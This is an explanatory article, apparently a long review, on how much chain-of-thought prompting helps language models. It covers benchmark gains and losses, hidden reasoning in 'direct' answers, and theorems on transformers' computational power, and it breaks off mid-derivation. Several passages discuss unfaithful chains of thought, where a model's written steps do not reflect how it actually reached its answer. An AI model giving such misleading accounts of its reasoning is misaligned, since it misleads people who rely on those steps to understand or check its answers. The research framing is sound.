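# The limits of chain-of-thought prompting as a way to get reasoning from language models

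## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and what was it taken to show?

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way of getting a language model to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. The prompt can include an instruction, such as a request to think step by step, or a few solved examples that show their working. The method got its name in 2022, when researchers at Google found that it sharply raised the scores of large models on arithmetic and logic problems without retraining them.

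The text that chain-of-thought prompting produces reads like a person's working on a problem, so many readers took it to be the model's reasoning and a record of how the model reached its answer. Critics mostly accept that the prompting raised scores, but they dispute both of these interpretations.

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written as p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) in Hanada's *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation with the new token included, until the answer is complete.

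A model's context is everything it can read at a given moment, including the question, any instructions or examples, and whatever it has written so far. Each step the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, just like the words the user typed.

A language model produces each token with one forward pass, a single run through its layers. The number of layers is fixed, so the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, used 48 layers per token whether the question was easy or hard. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) thought that models that could write working computer code still failed to add long numbers partly because they had to answer at once and so could not spend more computation on harder problems.

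Researchers kept the model's design unchanged but let it write on a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model first wrote that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8, and finally 86. When it reached the tens column, the 6 and the carried 1 were already in its context, so it only had to do a one-digit sum.

Most of these experiments trained the models on written-out steps. On evaluating polynomials, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 50.7% when trained this way and 31.8% when trained to answer directly. A larger model that was only shown four solved examples scored 20.1% when the examples included steps and 8.8% when they did not. Steps did not always help, however. When Nye and colleagues had only 374 training tasks for predicting the output of real Python programs, the model that wrote out each program's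 intermediate states scored 5%, while the one that answered directly scored 10%.

### One problem, three prompts

Researchers measure how much intermediate steps help by comparing the results with direct answers, which contain no intermediate text. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrated the difference with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The direct prompt began with a solved example about a man buying tennis balls, in which the solution was only a number. The model answered the apple question in the same style and gave 27, which is wrong.

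The apple question was the same in both prompts, but in the chain-of-thought version the tennis-ball example spelled out its arithmetic, adding 5 balls to 2 cans of 3 to get 11. The model followed that style too, writing that 23 minus 20 leaves 3 and that 3 plus 6 makes 9, and gave 9 as its answer.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, prompted models without examples. Their first prompt would contain only the apple question followed by the words "Let's think step by step", and the model would continue from there. A second prompt would then contain the question, the model's continuation and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model would complete with a number.

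The main results were the percentages of correct answers on two sets of arithmetic word problems. GSM8K contains grade-school problems that take several steps to solve, and MultiArith contains somewhat easier ones.

| Source | Prompt | Model | Test | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Eight worked examples | PaLM 540B (Google) | GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Wei and colleagues | Eight worked examples | GPT-3 175B (OpenAI) | GSM8K | 15.6 | 46.9 |
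| Kojima and colleagues | "Let's think step by step" | GPT-3 175B (OpenAI) | GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Kojima and colleagues | "Let's think step by step" | GPT-3 175B (OpenAI) | MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 |

The two direct scores for GPT-3 on GSM8K differ because one baseline included eight examples with answers but no steps, and the other had no examples. PaLM's 56.9% was slightly higher than the previous best of 55%, which came from a version of GPT-3 specially trained on such problems, with a second model ranking its solutions. Wei and colleagues found that writing out steps helped only large models. Below about 10 billion parameters, it mostly lowered scores, and the steps were fluent but illogical. All of these figures are for models from 2022 and don't show how much current models gain.

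Both titles claimed more than the scores showed, since one refers to eliciting reasoning and the other describes the models as reasoners. Kojima and colleagues defended this claim on the grounds that one fixed sentence had improved results on arithmetic, tracking shuffled objects and working out dates. They thought memorised answers were unlikely to explain such a broad effect, and took it as a sign of a general capacity for multi-step reasoning that ordinary prompts had left unused. Wei and colleagues were more cautious and left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

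### What the method promises

A formula describes the method compactly. Let x be the question together with its prompt, z the written steps and y the answer. Then:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the probability that the model writes the steps z given x, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that it then gives the answer y. The sum runs over every text z that the model could write, so the left side is the total probability of reaching y through written steps. This differs from the probability that the model gives y straight away, and *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses separate symbols for the two.

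Suppose that on the apple question a model writes sound steps 70% of the time, and then answers 9 in 98% of cases. The other 30% of the time it writes muddled steps, and then answers 9 only 10% of the time. The total probability of 9 is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.72. Whether this is higher than the probability of 9 when the model answers directly depends on the problem. According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), writing the steps first is useful when predicting the answer y from the question x alone is harder than predicting the steps z from x and then y from both.

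Nobody computes the full sum, because there are too many possible texts. Usually the model writes one chain and gives the answer it reaches. A common refinement is to sample many chains and take the most frequent final answer, which roughly estimates which y has the largest total. In tests by Kojima and colleagues, this raised PaLM's score on GSM8K with the step-by-step instruction from 43.0% to 70.1%.

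The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any text z, even nonsense. It has no term for whether the steps are valid or whether the answer follows from them. In the invented example, 0.03 of the 0.72 comes from muddled steps that happen to end in 9.

The 2022 papers include examples of both failures. One problem asked how many 6-inch pieces can be made from a 4-foot wire. A mid-sized version of PaLM wrongly multiplied 4 by 6 and gave the product, 24, instead of the right answer, 8. Another question asked what is necessary to get in shape and offered several options. GPT-3 listed exercise, a healthy diet and enough sleep in its steps, then chose "exercise", "muscle tone" and "sweat", though its steps had not mentioned the last two. Correct answers can also follow faulty reasoning, but this was rare in the one sample that Wei and colleagues checked by hand, where two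 of the 50 chains that ended in the right answer had reached it by coincidence.

Chain-of-thought prompting is a heuristic, a method that often works but carries no guarantee. In long addition, by contrast, anyone who follows the rules gets the right sum for numbers of any length, and a reader can check each line against the rules. A model's written steps come from the same next-token prediction as the rest of its text, and no rule forces one line to follow from another. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the method guarantees neither correct steps nor faithful ones.

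The results of chain-of-thought prompting can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. On MultiArith, "Let's think step by step" gave 78.7% accuracy, "Let's think" gave 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as asking for the answer directly. Kojima and colleagues found this by trying sixteen phrases, and left open how to find better ones automatically. Prompts with worked examples sometimes have the same weakness. Two members of Wei's team could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third could.

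### From a prompt to a trained habit

Since 2024, developers have also trained "reasoning models", which write long chains of thought without being prompted to. OpenAI's o1 was the first, and most flagship models are now reasoning models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes reasoning models as automating the 2022 trick by generating the helpful text themselves and then using it as input.

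Hanada shows the difference with one problem. Five apples cost $15. A shopper buys six apples and two oranges, pays $50 and gets $20 back. What does one orange cost? In February 2025, ChatGPT answered $5 when told to leave out its reasoning. When asked for its reasoning, it worked out the price of an apple and the total paid, and correctly answered $6. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, received the question with neither instruction. It still wrote out the steps, checked them, and then solved the problem again with algebra.

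The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek scored whether the final answer was right and whether the model put its thinking between the required markers. As training went on, the model wrote longer responses and its answers improved. DeepSeek did not score the steps themselves, so a chain that reached the right answer through a lucky error scored as high as a sound one.

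An older proposal, *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023), has a similar feature. It treats the steps as a hidden variable and adjusts the model to raise the sum in the formula for known correct answers. The adjustment is guided by chains that the model is likely to write and that fit the correct answer. The validity of the steps matters only to the extent that valid steps are more likely to lead to that answer.

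Evidence about prompted steps therefore does not automatically apply to reasoning models, or the other way round. For example, a model that has learned to write steps may no longer depend on a well-chosen phrase in the prompt. But a reasoning model still writes one token at a time and uses its own text as context.

### Three claims about the steps

Discussions of chain of thought often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

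The accuracy claim is that a model gets more answers right when it writes out steps first. In principle, this is simple to test by giving the same model the same questions with and without steps and counting the correct answers. The 2022 results directly support the claim for the models and tasks tested.

The reasoning claim is that the steps are the model's actual reasoning, with each step drawn from the ones before until the model reaches its answer. Higher scores are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the text could help in some other way. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suspects that the steps mainly fill the context with text that makes a good answer more likely to come next, much as a person mumbles to jog their memory. By contrast, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that his company's model "is reasoning like a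 human would".

The explanation claim is that a reader can learn from the steps why the model gave its answer. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behavior, but added that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question. Researchers call the steps faithful if they reflect how the model reached its answer, and testing this takes separate experiments. Training gives no particular reason to expect faithfulness because, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, developers train language models to produce plausible text, which need not describe the models' internal processes accurately.

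The reasoning claim can be true when the explanation claim is false, and vice versa. A model might write a flawless derivation of an answer it had actually taken from a hint in the question, and the text would be good reasoning but a poor explanation. If a model copied a number from the example above and said so, the text would explain the answer but contain hardly any reasoning. In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell said that the steps improve results but are not necessarily faithful, and that much of the text is dispensable.

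One response to the missing guarantee is to move the inference into a program outside the model. This program can be a solver, which derives the answer from a formal statement of the problem, or a verifier, which checks the model's proposals against exact rules. The other response, context shaping, leaves the inference to the model and tries to improve its answers by changing its input.

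## How much does asking for steps improve answers, and on which tasks?

Asking for steps improves answers substantially on mathematics and formal logic, but only slightly on most other questions. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *To CoT or not to CoT?* by pooling published results and then running their own tests.

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons in total. Asking for steps added an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words by a fixed rule, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.9% across these three categories, and from 56.1% to 56.8% across all the others. They did not count the smaller rise as a success, because writing steps takes extra computation. A user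 could spend the same computation on asking the question in several ways and combining the answers.

Their own tests covered 14 models and 20 datasets and showed the same pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Asking for steps made little or no difference on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. One commonsense question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Answering it takes some reasoning, but unlike 12 × 4, it has no agreed formal system for working out the answer.

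Asking for steps raised scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the total gain came from cases in which an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate. This links the gain to calculation, but the test is rough because the equals sign can come from the model's own response. The test therefore partly sorts questions by how the model answered them, and a user can't always apply it in advance.

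There were exceptions. Ten of the 14 models improved significantly on StrategyQA, whose questions are designed to need several steps. Six improved on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries where the culprit must have a motive, the means and an opportunity. Sprague and colleagues attribute most of the gain from asking for steps to more accurate calculation, though solvers usually calculated even more accurately.

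### Averages, consistency and time

A model's average score can rise without the model becoming more dependable. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each model every question 25 times with each prompt. One prompt told the model to think step by step, and another told it to answer directly, without explanation or thinking.

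| | Models without built-in reasoning | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average accuracy (points) | From +4.4 (GPT-4o-mini, not significant) to +13.5 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | From −3.3 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to +3.1 (o4-mini) |
| Change in share of questions right all 25 times (points) | From −17.2 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to +10.1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | −13.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, no significant change for the others |
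| Extra time | 35–600% | 20–80% |

Asking for steps can raise a model's average score while making it less consistently correct. Suppose steps raise its score on a hard question from 5 right answers in 25 tries to 20, and lower its score on an easy one from 25 to 24. The average goes up, but the model no longer gets the easy question right every time. Meincke and colleagues think something like this happened, with steps helping on hard questions and introducing occasional errors on easy ones.

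The small gains for reasoning models make sense because the test mostly measured what a request for steps adds to the steps these models already write. Many of the other models also wrote out some reasoning when given the question with no instructions. Telling those other models to answer directly could lower their accuracy by suppressing reasoning they would otherwise have written.

All of these models are now more than a year old. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested current models on 544 questions that people find easy. They changed a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, instead of adding a request for steps. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the main score is the estimated chance that a model answers all four correctly on each of four attempts, which requires 16 correct answers.

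Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 29 tokens of reasoning per question at the low setting and 6,616 at the high setting. The extra reasoning raised its score on mathematical and algorithmic tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%. On visual tasks, such as counting objects in a picture, its score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers across 18 models, although only 58% of the questions included an image. Extra text gives a model another chance to catch a calculation error, but if the model has misread the picture, it may keep reasoning from that mistake.

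The 16-answer score magnifies small differences in accuracy. Over all tasks, the high setting raised Carbon's score from 63.1% to 80.5%, but its accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 90.9% to 95.6%. Extra reasoning made this model more consistent, whereas the step-by-step prompt had made several of the 2024 models less consistent. More reasoning did not measurably improve Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 86.8% at its low setting and 85.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday requests.

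### Tasks where steps lower accuracy

On some tasks, asking for steps makes answers less accurate. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied pattern learning, in which the prompt shows a few inputs with their outputs and the model has to work out the output for a new input. Some tasks involved transforming grids of symbols, and others involved translating English into an artificial language. Across 16 models and nine datasets, direct answers were on average 5.1 points more accurate than answers with steps. Two more elaborate prompting methods, ReAct and Tree-of-Thought, were 8.0 and 9.6 points less accurate than direct answers.

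The gap was widest on the symbolic tasks. This seems to contradict Sprague and colleagues, but arithmetic word problems use rules the model has already learned, while pattern tasks require it to infer the rule first. Zheng and colleagues tested these two abilities separately on two of the datasets and found that models were worse at stating the rule behind the examples than at applying the correct rule once they had it. When a model writes down a wrong rule, the rest of its answer has to build on that mistake or ignore it.

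A second cause is the distance that written steps put between the examples and the answer. Zheng and colleagues suspected that this makes the examples harder for the model to use. To check, they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer. Moving the model's steps in front of the examples improved its accuracy, though it still did worse than when it answered directly. On two datasets the filler did less harm than real steps, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

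Models also reached right answers from wrong rules. On one of the translation datasets, they both found the correct rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet 16.7% of their answers with steps were right. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model writing out steps still uses the same unwritten method as when it answers directly, and that this method often produces the right answer despite faulty written steps. Their evidence is indirect, because they counted the unwritten method as successful whenever the same model got the same question right in a separate, direct attempt.

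The problem persisted in 2025, even in a model trained to reason. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% on three of the datasets. Two ordinary models that answered directly, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, scored 28.4% and 26.5% using a small fraction of the tokens.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used psychology research to look for tasks on which asking for steps makes models' answers worse. They tested six tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words, and found that models did clearly worse on three.

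The first task was learning an artificial grammar. A model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it wrote out steps. Seven of the eight models tested both ways did worse with steps, most of them by less than 10 points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o scored 94.0% by answering directly. The 36.3-point gap is the largest that Liu and colleagues report, but it compares two different models because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning.

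In the second task, models had to recognise a face among similar ones, and all six models tested did worse with steps. In the third, models had to learn labels that followed a general rule with exceptions, and with steps they needed up to 331% more rounds of practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that language is poorly suited to fine visual detail, and that putting things into words favours broad rules over arbitrary exceptions. These limits would apply to both people and language models.

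On the other three tasks, asking for steps did not affect models the way deliberation affects people. Deliberation makes people worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other, but steps generally helped models do this. Most people have no training in formal logic, whereas models are trained on a great deal of it. Steps also helped models choose between options with many features, probably because the whole list stays in the model's context while a person has to remember it. Steps made little difference on a spatial puzzle about tilting glasses of water.

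More recent tests also give mixed results. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about what someone really meant in a social situation, but it hurt on some trick questions and simple physics questions where the first answer had been right. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models failed more often when they reasoned longer about what other people believe. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced these failures, which suggests that the length itself caused some of them and wasn't only a sign of hard questions.

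### How direct is a direct answer?

Nearly all of these gains and losses are differences from a direct answer, which is supposed to contain no steps. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models sometimes keep reasoning even when told to answer directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models do this even with their reasoning mode switched off. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, nothing prevented the model from writing steps in its "direct" answer. When it does write them, the comparison no longer measures the full effect of reasoning in steps.

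Ariel and colleagues therefore compared answers to a step-by-step prompt with two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they also wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after 16 more tokens, which left no room for steps.

The main experiment used 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. The models answered questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). Each question appeared with 24 randomly drawn versions of the prompt, so that the results would not depend on one wording.

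To estimate how often a model reasons when told not to, Ariel and colleagues measured w, the share of its answers under that instruction that were longer than 16 tokens. The average w was 43% on both mathematics tests and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, but it varied widely between models, from 0% to 100% on GSM8K alone.

A long answer does not always contain reasoning. In a sample graded by a language model, 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard contained a real step toward the answer. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. At most 1% of short answers contained a step. w is therefore an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

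The hidden steps improved the answers. On the MATH-500 questions where models gave long requested answers, 38.0% of those answers were right, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of answers to the step-by-step prompt. On the remaining questions, 24.3% of requested answers and 27.9% of forced answers were right.

A difference between the two groups of questions could explain these figures, so Ariel and colleagues also tried four wordings of the request for a final answer. A model's w changed with the wording. In every model where w changed substantially, requested answers were more accurate under the wordings that produced more long answers, while forced accuracy hardly changed. Even when the prompt banned showing any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers on GSM8K were still long.

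### Correcting for hidden steps

The effect of hidden steps on a measured gain follows from simple algebra. Let C be a model's accuracy with the step-by-step prompt, F its accuracy when forced and R its accuracy when asked for a direct answer. Assume that long requested answers are as accurate as answers with steps, and that short ones are as accurate as forced answers. Then:

R = w · C + (1 − w) · F

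Subtracting both sides from C gives the gain measured against requested answers:

C − R = (1 − w) · (C − F)

The two gains are equal when w is 0, and the gain against requested answers is zero when w is 1, however much the model depends on writing out its steps. Ariel and colleagues use the formula to estimate the gain against requested answers from the gain measured against forced ones.

Their clearest example is Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 MATH-500 questions, the step-by-step prompt raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced answers. Its w was 79%, so the formula predicts a gain of (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, over requested answers, which is close to the measured 2.7. Hidden steps therefore account for most of the difference between the two measured gains.

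The assumptions behind the formula are only approximately true. Long requested answers were somewhat less accurate than answers with steps, and models wrote more of them on harder questions. Predicting which of two models gains more from steps would be a better test of the formula.

Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models in this way. In about one pair in five, the model that gained more against requested answers gained less against forced ones. Even among the 314 pairs on MATH-500 whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both measures, 50 changed order. Switching between two versions of the prompt had much less effect, leaving 92–96% of pairs in the same order.

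| Test | Average w | Pairs that change order | Pairs in the wrong order after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 83 of 406 (20%) | 48 |
| MATH-500 | 43% | 84 of 406 (21%) | 24 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32% | 68 of 378 (18%) | 70 |
| HotpotQA | 37% | 84 of 406 (21%) | 88 |

The correction removed most of the flips on MATH-500 and fewer than half on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, it worked only when Ariel and colleagues also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, which cut the number of pairs in the wrong order from 85 to 47.

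They held back HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, until they had finished the other analyses, and the correction failed on it. Many of the answers are long names, so most replies of more than 16 tokens were just an answer, and only 20% contained reasoning. Steps also had a median gain of only 0.7 points over forced answers, so small differences between the two kinds of direct answer were enough to reorder the models.

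### Which earlier conclusions are weaker now?

The conclusion most open to doubt is that strong models no longer benefit from steps. Meincke and colleagues found that steps help non-reasoning models most, but they relied on requested answers, and strong models can already reason when asked for a direct answer. When Ariel and colleagues used requested answers on MATH-500, the gain from steps was only 0.3 points larger for each extra 10 points of direct-answer accuracy. When they used forced answers, it was 10.7 points larger. On GSM8K, stronger models appeared to gain less from steps by one measure and more by the other.

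The strongest models do not necessarily gain the most. Qwen4-Max was the most accurate model on both mathematics tests, but its 16.0-point gain on MATH-500 was far below the median of 43.6 points for the 29 open models. It already got most of the questions right when forced to answer at once, so it had less room to improve. The evidence indicates that written steps still help such a model, though they may help it less than they help weaker ones.

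Meincke and colleagues' practical advice holds up better. Someone deciding whether to add "think step by step" to a prompt needs to know what the model would do without it, including any steps it would write anyway. If the phrase adds little accuracy and a lot of time, there is no reason to use it. Forcing an answer by beginning the model's reply for it is a more useful, though imperfect, test of how much the model depends on written steps. One Qwen model scored 50.7% on MATH-500 when forced and only 36.2% when asked, although it rarely wrote steps in either case, so beginning the reply can evidently change the answer in other ways.

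The 2022 finding that steps help larger models more also depends on the measure. Ariel and colleagues tested it on eight series of models, each made by one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, gains over requested answers rose with model size in seven series, but gains over forced answers did so in only four. On BIG-Bench Hard, the counts were six for requested answers and eight for forced ones. The claim that steps harm the smallest models rarely held under either measure.

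Adding five solved examples without steps lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 points when models were asked for a direct answer, but raised it by 2.9 points when they were forced to give one. The examples led the models to reply with only a number, and w fell from 44% to 4%. Part of the apparent harm therefore came from losing steps the models would otherwise have written.

Sprague and colleagues' main finding holds up well. They had checked that direct answers gave the result early in the response, and Ariel and colleagues repeated the comparison between symbolic and language tasks on BIG-Bench Hard. Steps helped symbolic tasks more than language tasks, by 14.5 points when the direct answers used for comparison were only requested and by 18.2 points when they were forced. Steps probably also caused the losses that Liu and colleagues reported, though the size of those losses is less certain.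 They requested direct answers without forcing them, but if some of those answers included harmful steps, the study would have underestimated the harm.

The choice of measure also affects which models a team picks to run with steps. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that has the budget to use steps with only a third of its models and wants to pick those that gain most. If the team chose by gains over forced answers but then asked its other models for the final answer, it lost an extra 13.1 points per chosen model on MATH-500. A small trial that split its questions evenly between the two kinds of direct answer limited the worst losses on all four tests, including HotpotQA.

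A clean comparison of answers with and without reasoning is becoming harder for the newest models. Three leading developers no longer let users turn off reasoning in their flagship models, so an evaluator can only ask for a direct answer or write the start of the answer for the model.

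## Does the gain come from the words or from the extra computation?

When a model writes "3 plus 6 makes 9" before answering, it puts a useful number into its context and runs one forward pass for every token in the sentence. Either could explain why writing out steps raises accuracy. Theorists have worked out what a language model can compute with and without the extra tokens, and experimenters have replaced the words with dots or with vectors that are never decoded into words.

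### Why one forward pass may not be enough

Nearly all language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has a part called attention, which lets each token's position collect information from earlier positions, and a part that processes that information. A layer can use only what the layers below it have worked out. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the steps have to happen in successive layers, and the model can run out of layers.

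Writing a token lets the model continue a calculation beyond the layers of a single forward pass. The last layer determines the token, which then enters the first layer of the next pass. In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, a direct answer can use at most 48 layers in sequence, but an answer that follows 100 written tokens can use about 4,800.

Suppose someone places cups A, B and C in a row and makes five swaps. A model that writes down the order after each swap produces the middle column of this table.

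| Swap | Order afterwards | Position of cup A |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C | left |
| Left and middle | B A C | middle |
| Middle and right | B C A | right |
| Left and right | A C B | left |
| Left and middle | C A B | middle |
| Middle and right | C B A | right |

To write each line, the model needs only the previous line and the next swap, because the previous line already reflects all the earlier swaps. If the question is only where a ball under cup A ends up, the model can carry just a single word for the ball's position from step to step.

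A model that answers directly has to combine all the swaps within its layers. It could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 swaps would take ten rounds of merging instead of 1,000 steps. A deep model therefore has enough layers for five swaps, but the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps while the number of layers stays the same.

With three cups, a more sophisticated method works at a fixed depth no matter how many swaps there are. Such a method probably doesn't exist for five cups. The mathematician David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking the order of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Theorists widely believe that no fixed depth is enough for all of these problems.

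### What the theorems prove

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. The table gives the paper's results for an input of n tokens. The last row comes from a review, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
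|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which a computer can solve with very little memory |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, including the order of five cups |
| A polynomial number, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
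| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

A few steps therefore add little, since L is not much larger than TC⁰. A number of steps proportional to the input's length adds a clear new ability if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as theorists believe.

The proofs use the written tokens to record the steps of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step, recording the symbol the machine wrote, the direction it moved and its internal state. To take the next step, the transformer adds up all the moves to find the machine's current position, looks up the last symbol written there, and applies the machine's rule.

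These proofs apply to an idealised transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of its internal numbers grow slowly with the length of the input. In their constructions, the transformer divides its attention equally among the best-matching positions, and they slightly change how it rescales its numbers between layers.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Guhao Feng and colleagues, 2023) studied two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, using arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at a fixed prime, such as 11. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a transformer of fixed depth can't answer all such problems directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial, but a transformer of constant size can solve them by writing out the steps. In experiments, three-layer transformers trained to write out the steps solved almost every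 problem, while five-layer transformers trained to answer directly got worse as the problems grew.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied transformers whose internal numbers have fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. Without steps, such a transformer can't even tell in general whether a list contains an odd number of 1s. With T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, roughly by writing the output of one gate at a time. Their theorem allows a different transformer for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal used one transformer for all lengths. Li and colleagues also trained shallow transformers on tasks such as combining rearrangements of five objects, and steps greatly improved their accuracy.

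### How many steps a problem needs

Other theorems set a minimum number of tokens that a transformer must write to solve certain problems. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that an ordinary computer needs at most roughly n² + t² operations to simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t tokens. If a problem takes a computer at least n⁴ operations, the transformer must therefore write at least about n² tokens, however it was trained.

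In *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, Pablo Barceló, Alexander Kozachinskiy and Tomasz Steifer (2025) found exactly how many chain-of-thought steps a one-layer transformer needs for some tasks. In one task, a table gives a next entry for each entry, and the model must find where a chain of k look-ups ends. If its attention reads only the best-matching position, the model needs exactly k steps.

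In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Alireza Amiri and colleagues (2025) studied transformers with any fixed number of layers, again assuming that attention reads only one position at a time. To decide whether a list contains an odd number of 1s, a problem called parity, such a transformer needs a number of steps proportional to the length of the list. They found similar minimums for multiplying numbers and for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

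These minimums depend on how attention works. A transformer whose attention can average over many positions can in principle compute parity in one pass, because averaging lets it count the 1s. So no theorem gives the number of tokens a commercial model needs for a particular problem, though the results explain why harder problems tend to need longer chains.

### What a model can compute and what it learns

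The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a prompt will bring out the right procedure. Merrill and Sabharwal say they studied expressive power, not learnability, and suggest research on how reinforcement learning might help models use the power that intermediate steps provide.

This gap can be large for parity. One pass can compute it in principle, but transformers trained to answer directly usually fail on longer lists. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin (2024) explain that they fail because changing any single digit reverses the answer. A transformer needs very finely tuned weights to compute such a function over long lists, and training rarely finds them. When the model writes a running result, each step depends on only two digits. Written steps can therefore make a problem easier to learn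 even when the model already has enough layers to solve it.

Trained models also make mistakes, unlike the constructed networks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. A model that has learned a sound procedure can therefore still fail on a long problem.

### Steps that join separate facts

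Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, gave a different explanation for the gain, based on the model's training data. Texts usually discuss closely related things together. A model may have been trained on many texts that link A with B, and many that link B with C, but almost none that mention both A and C. It has little basis for estimating C directly from A, but it can first work out B and use that to estimate C.

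With A, B and C as events, and assuming that A affects C only through B, probability theory gives:

p(C | A) = p(B | A) · p(C | B) + p(not B | A) · p(C | not B)

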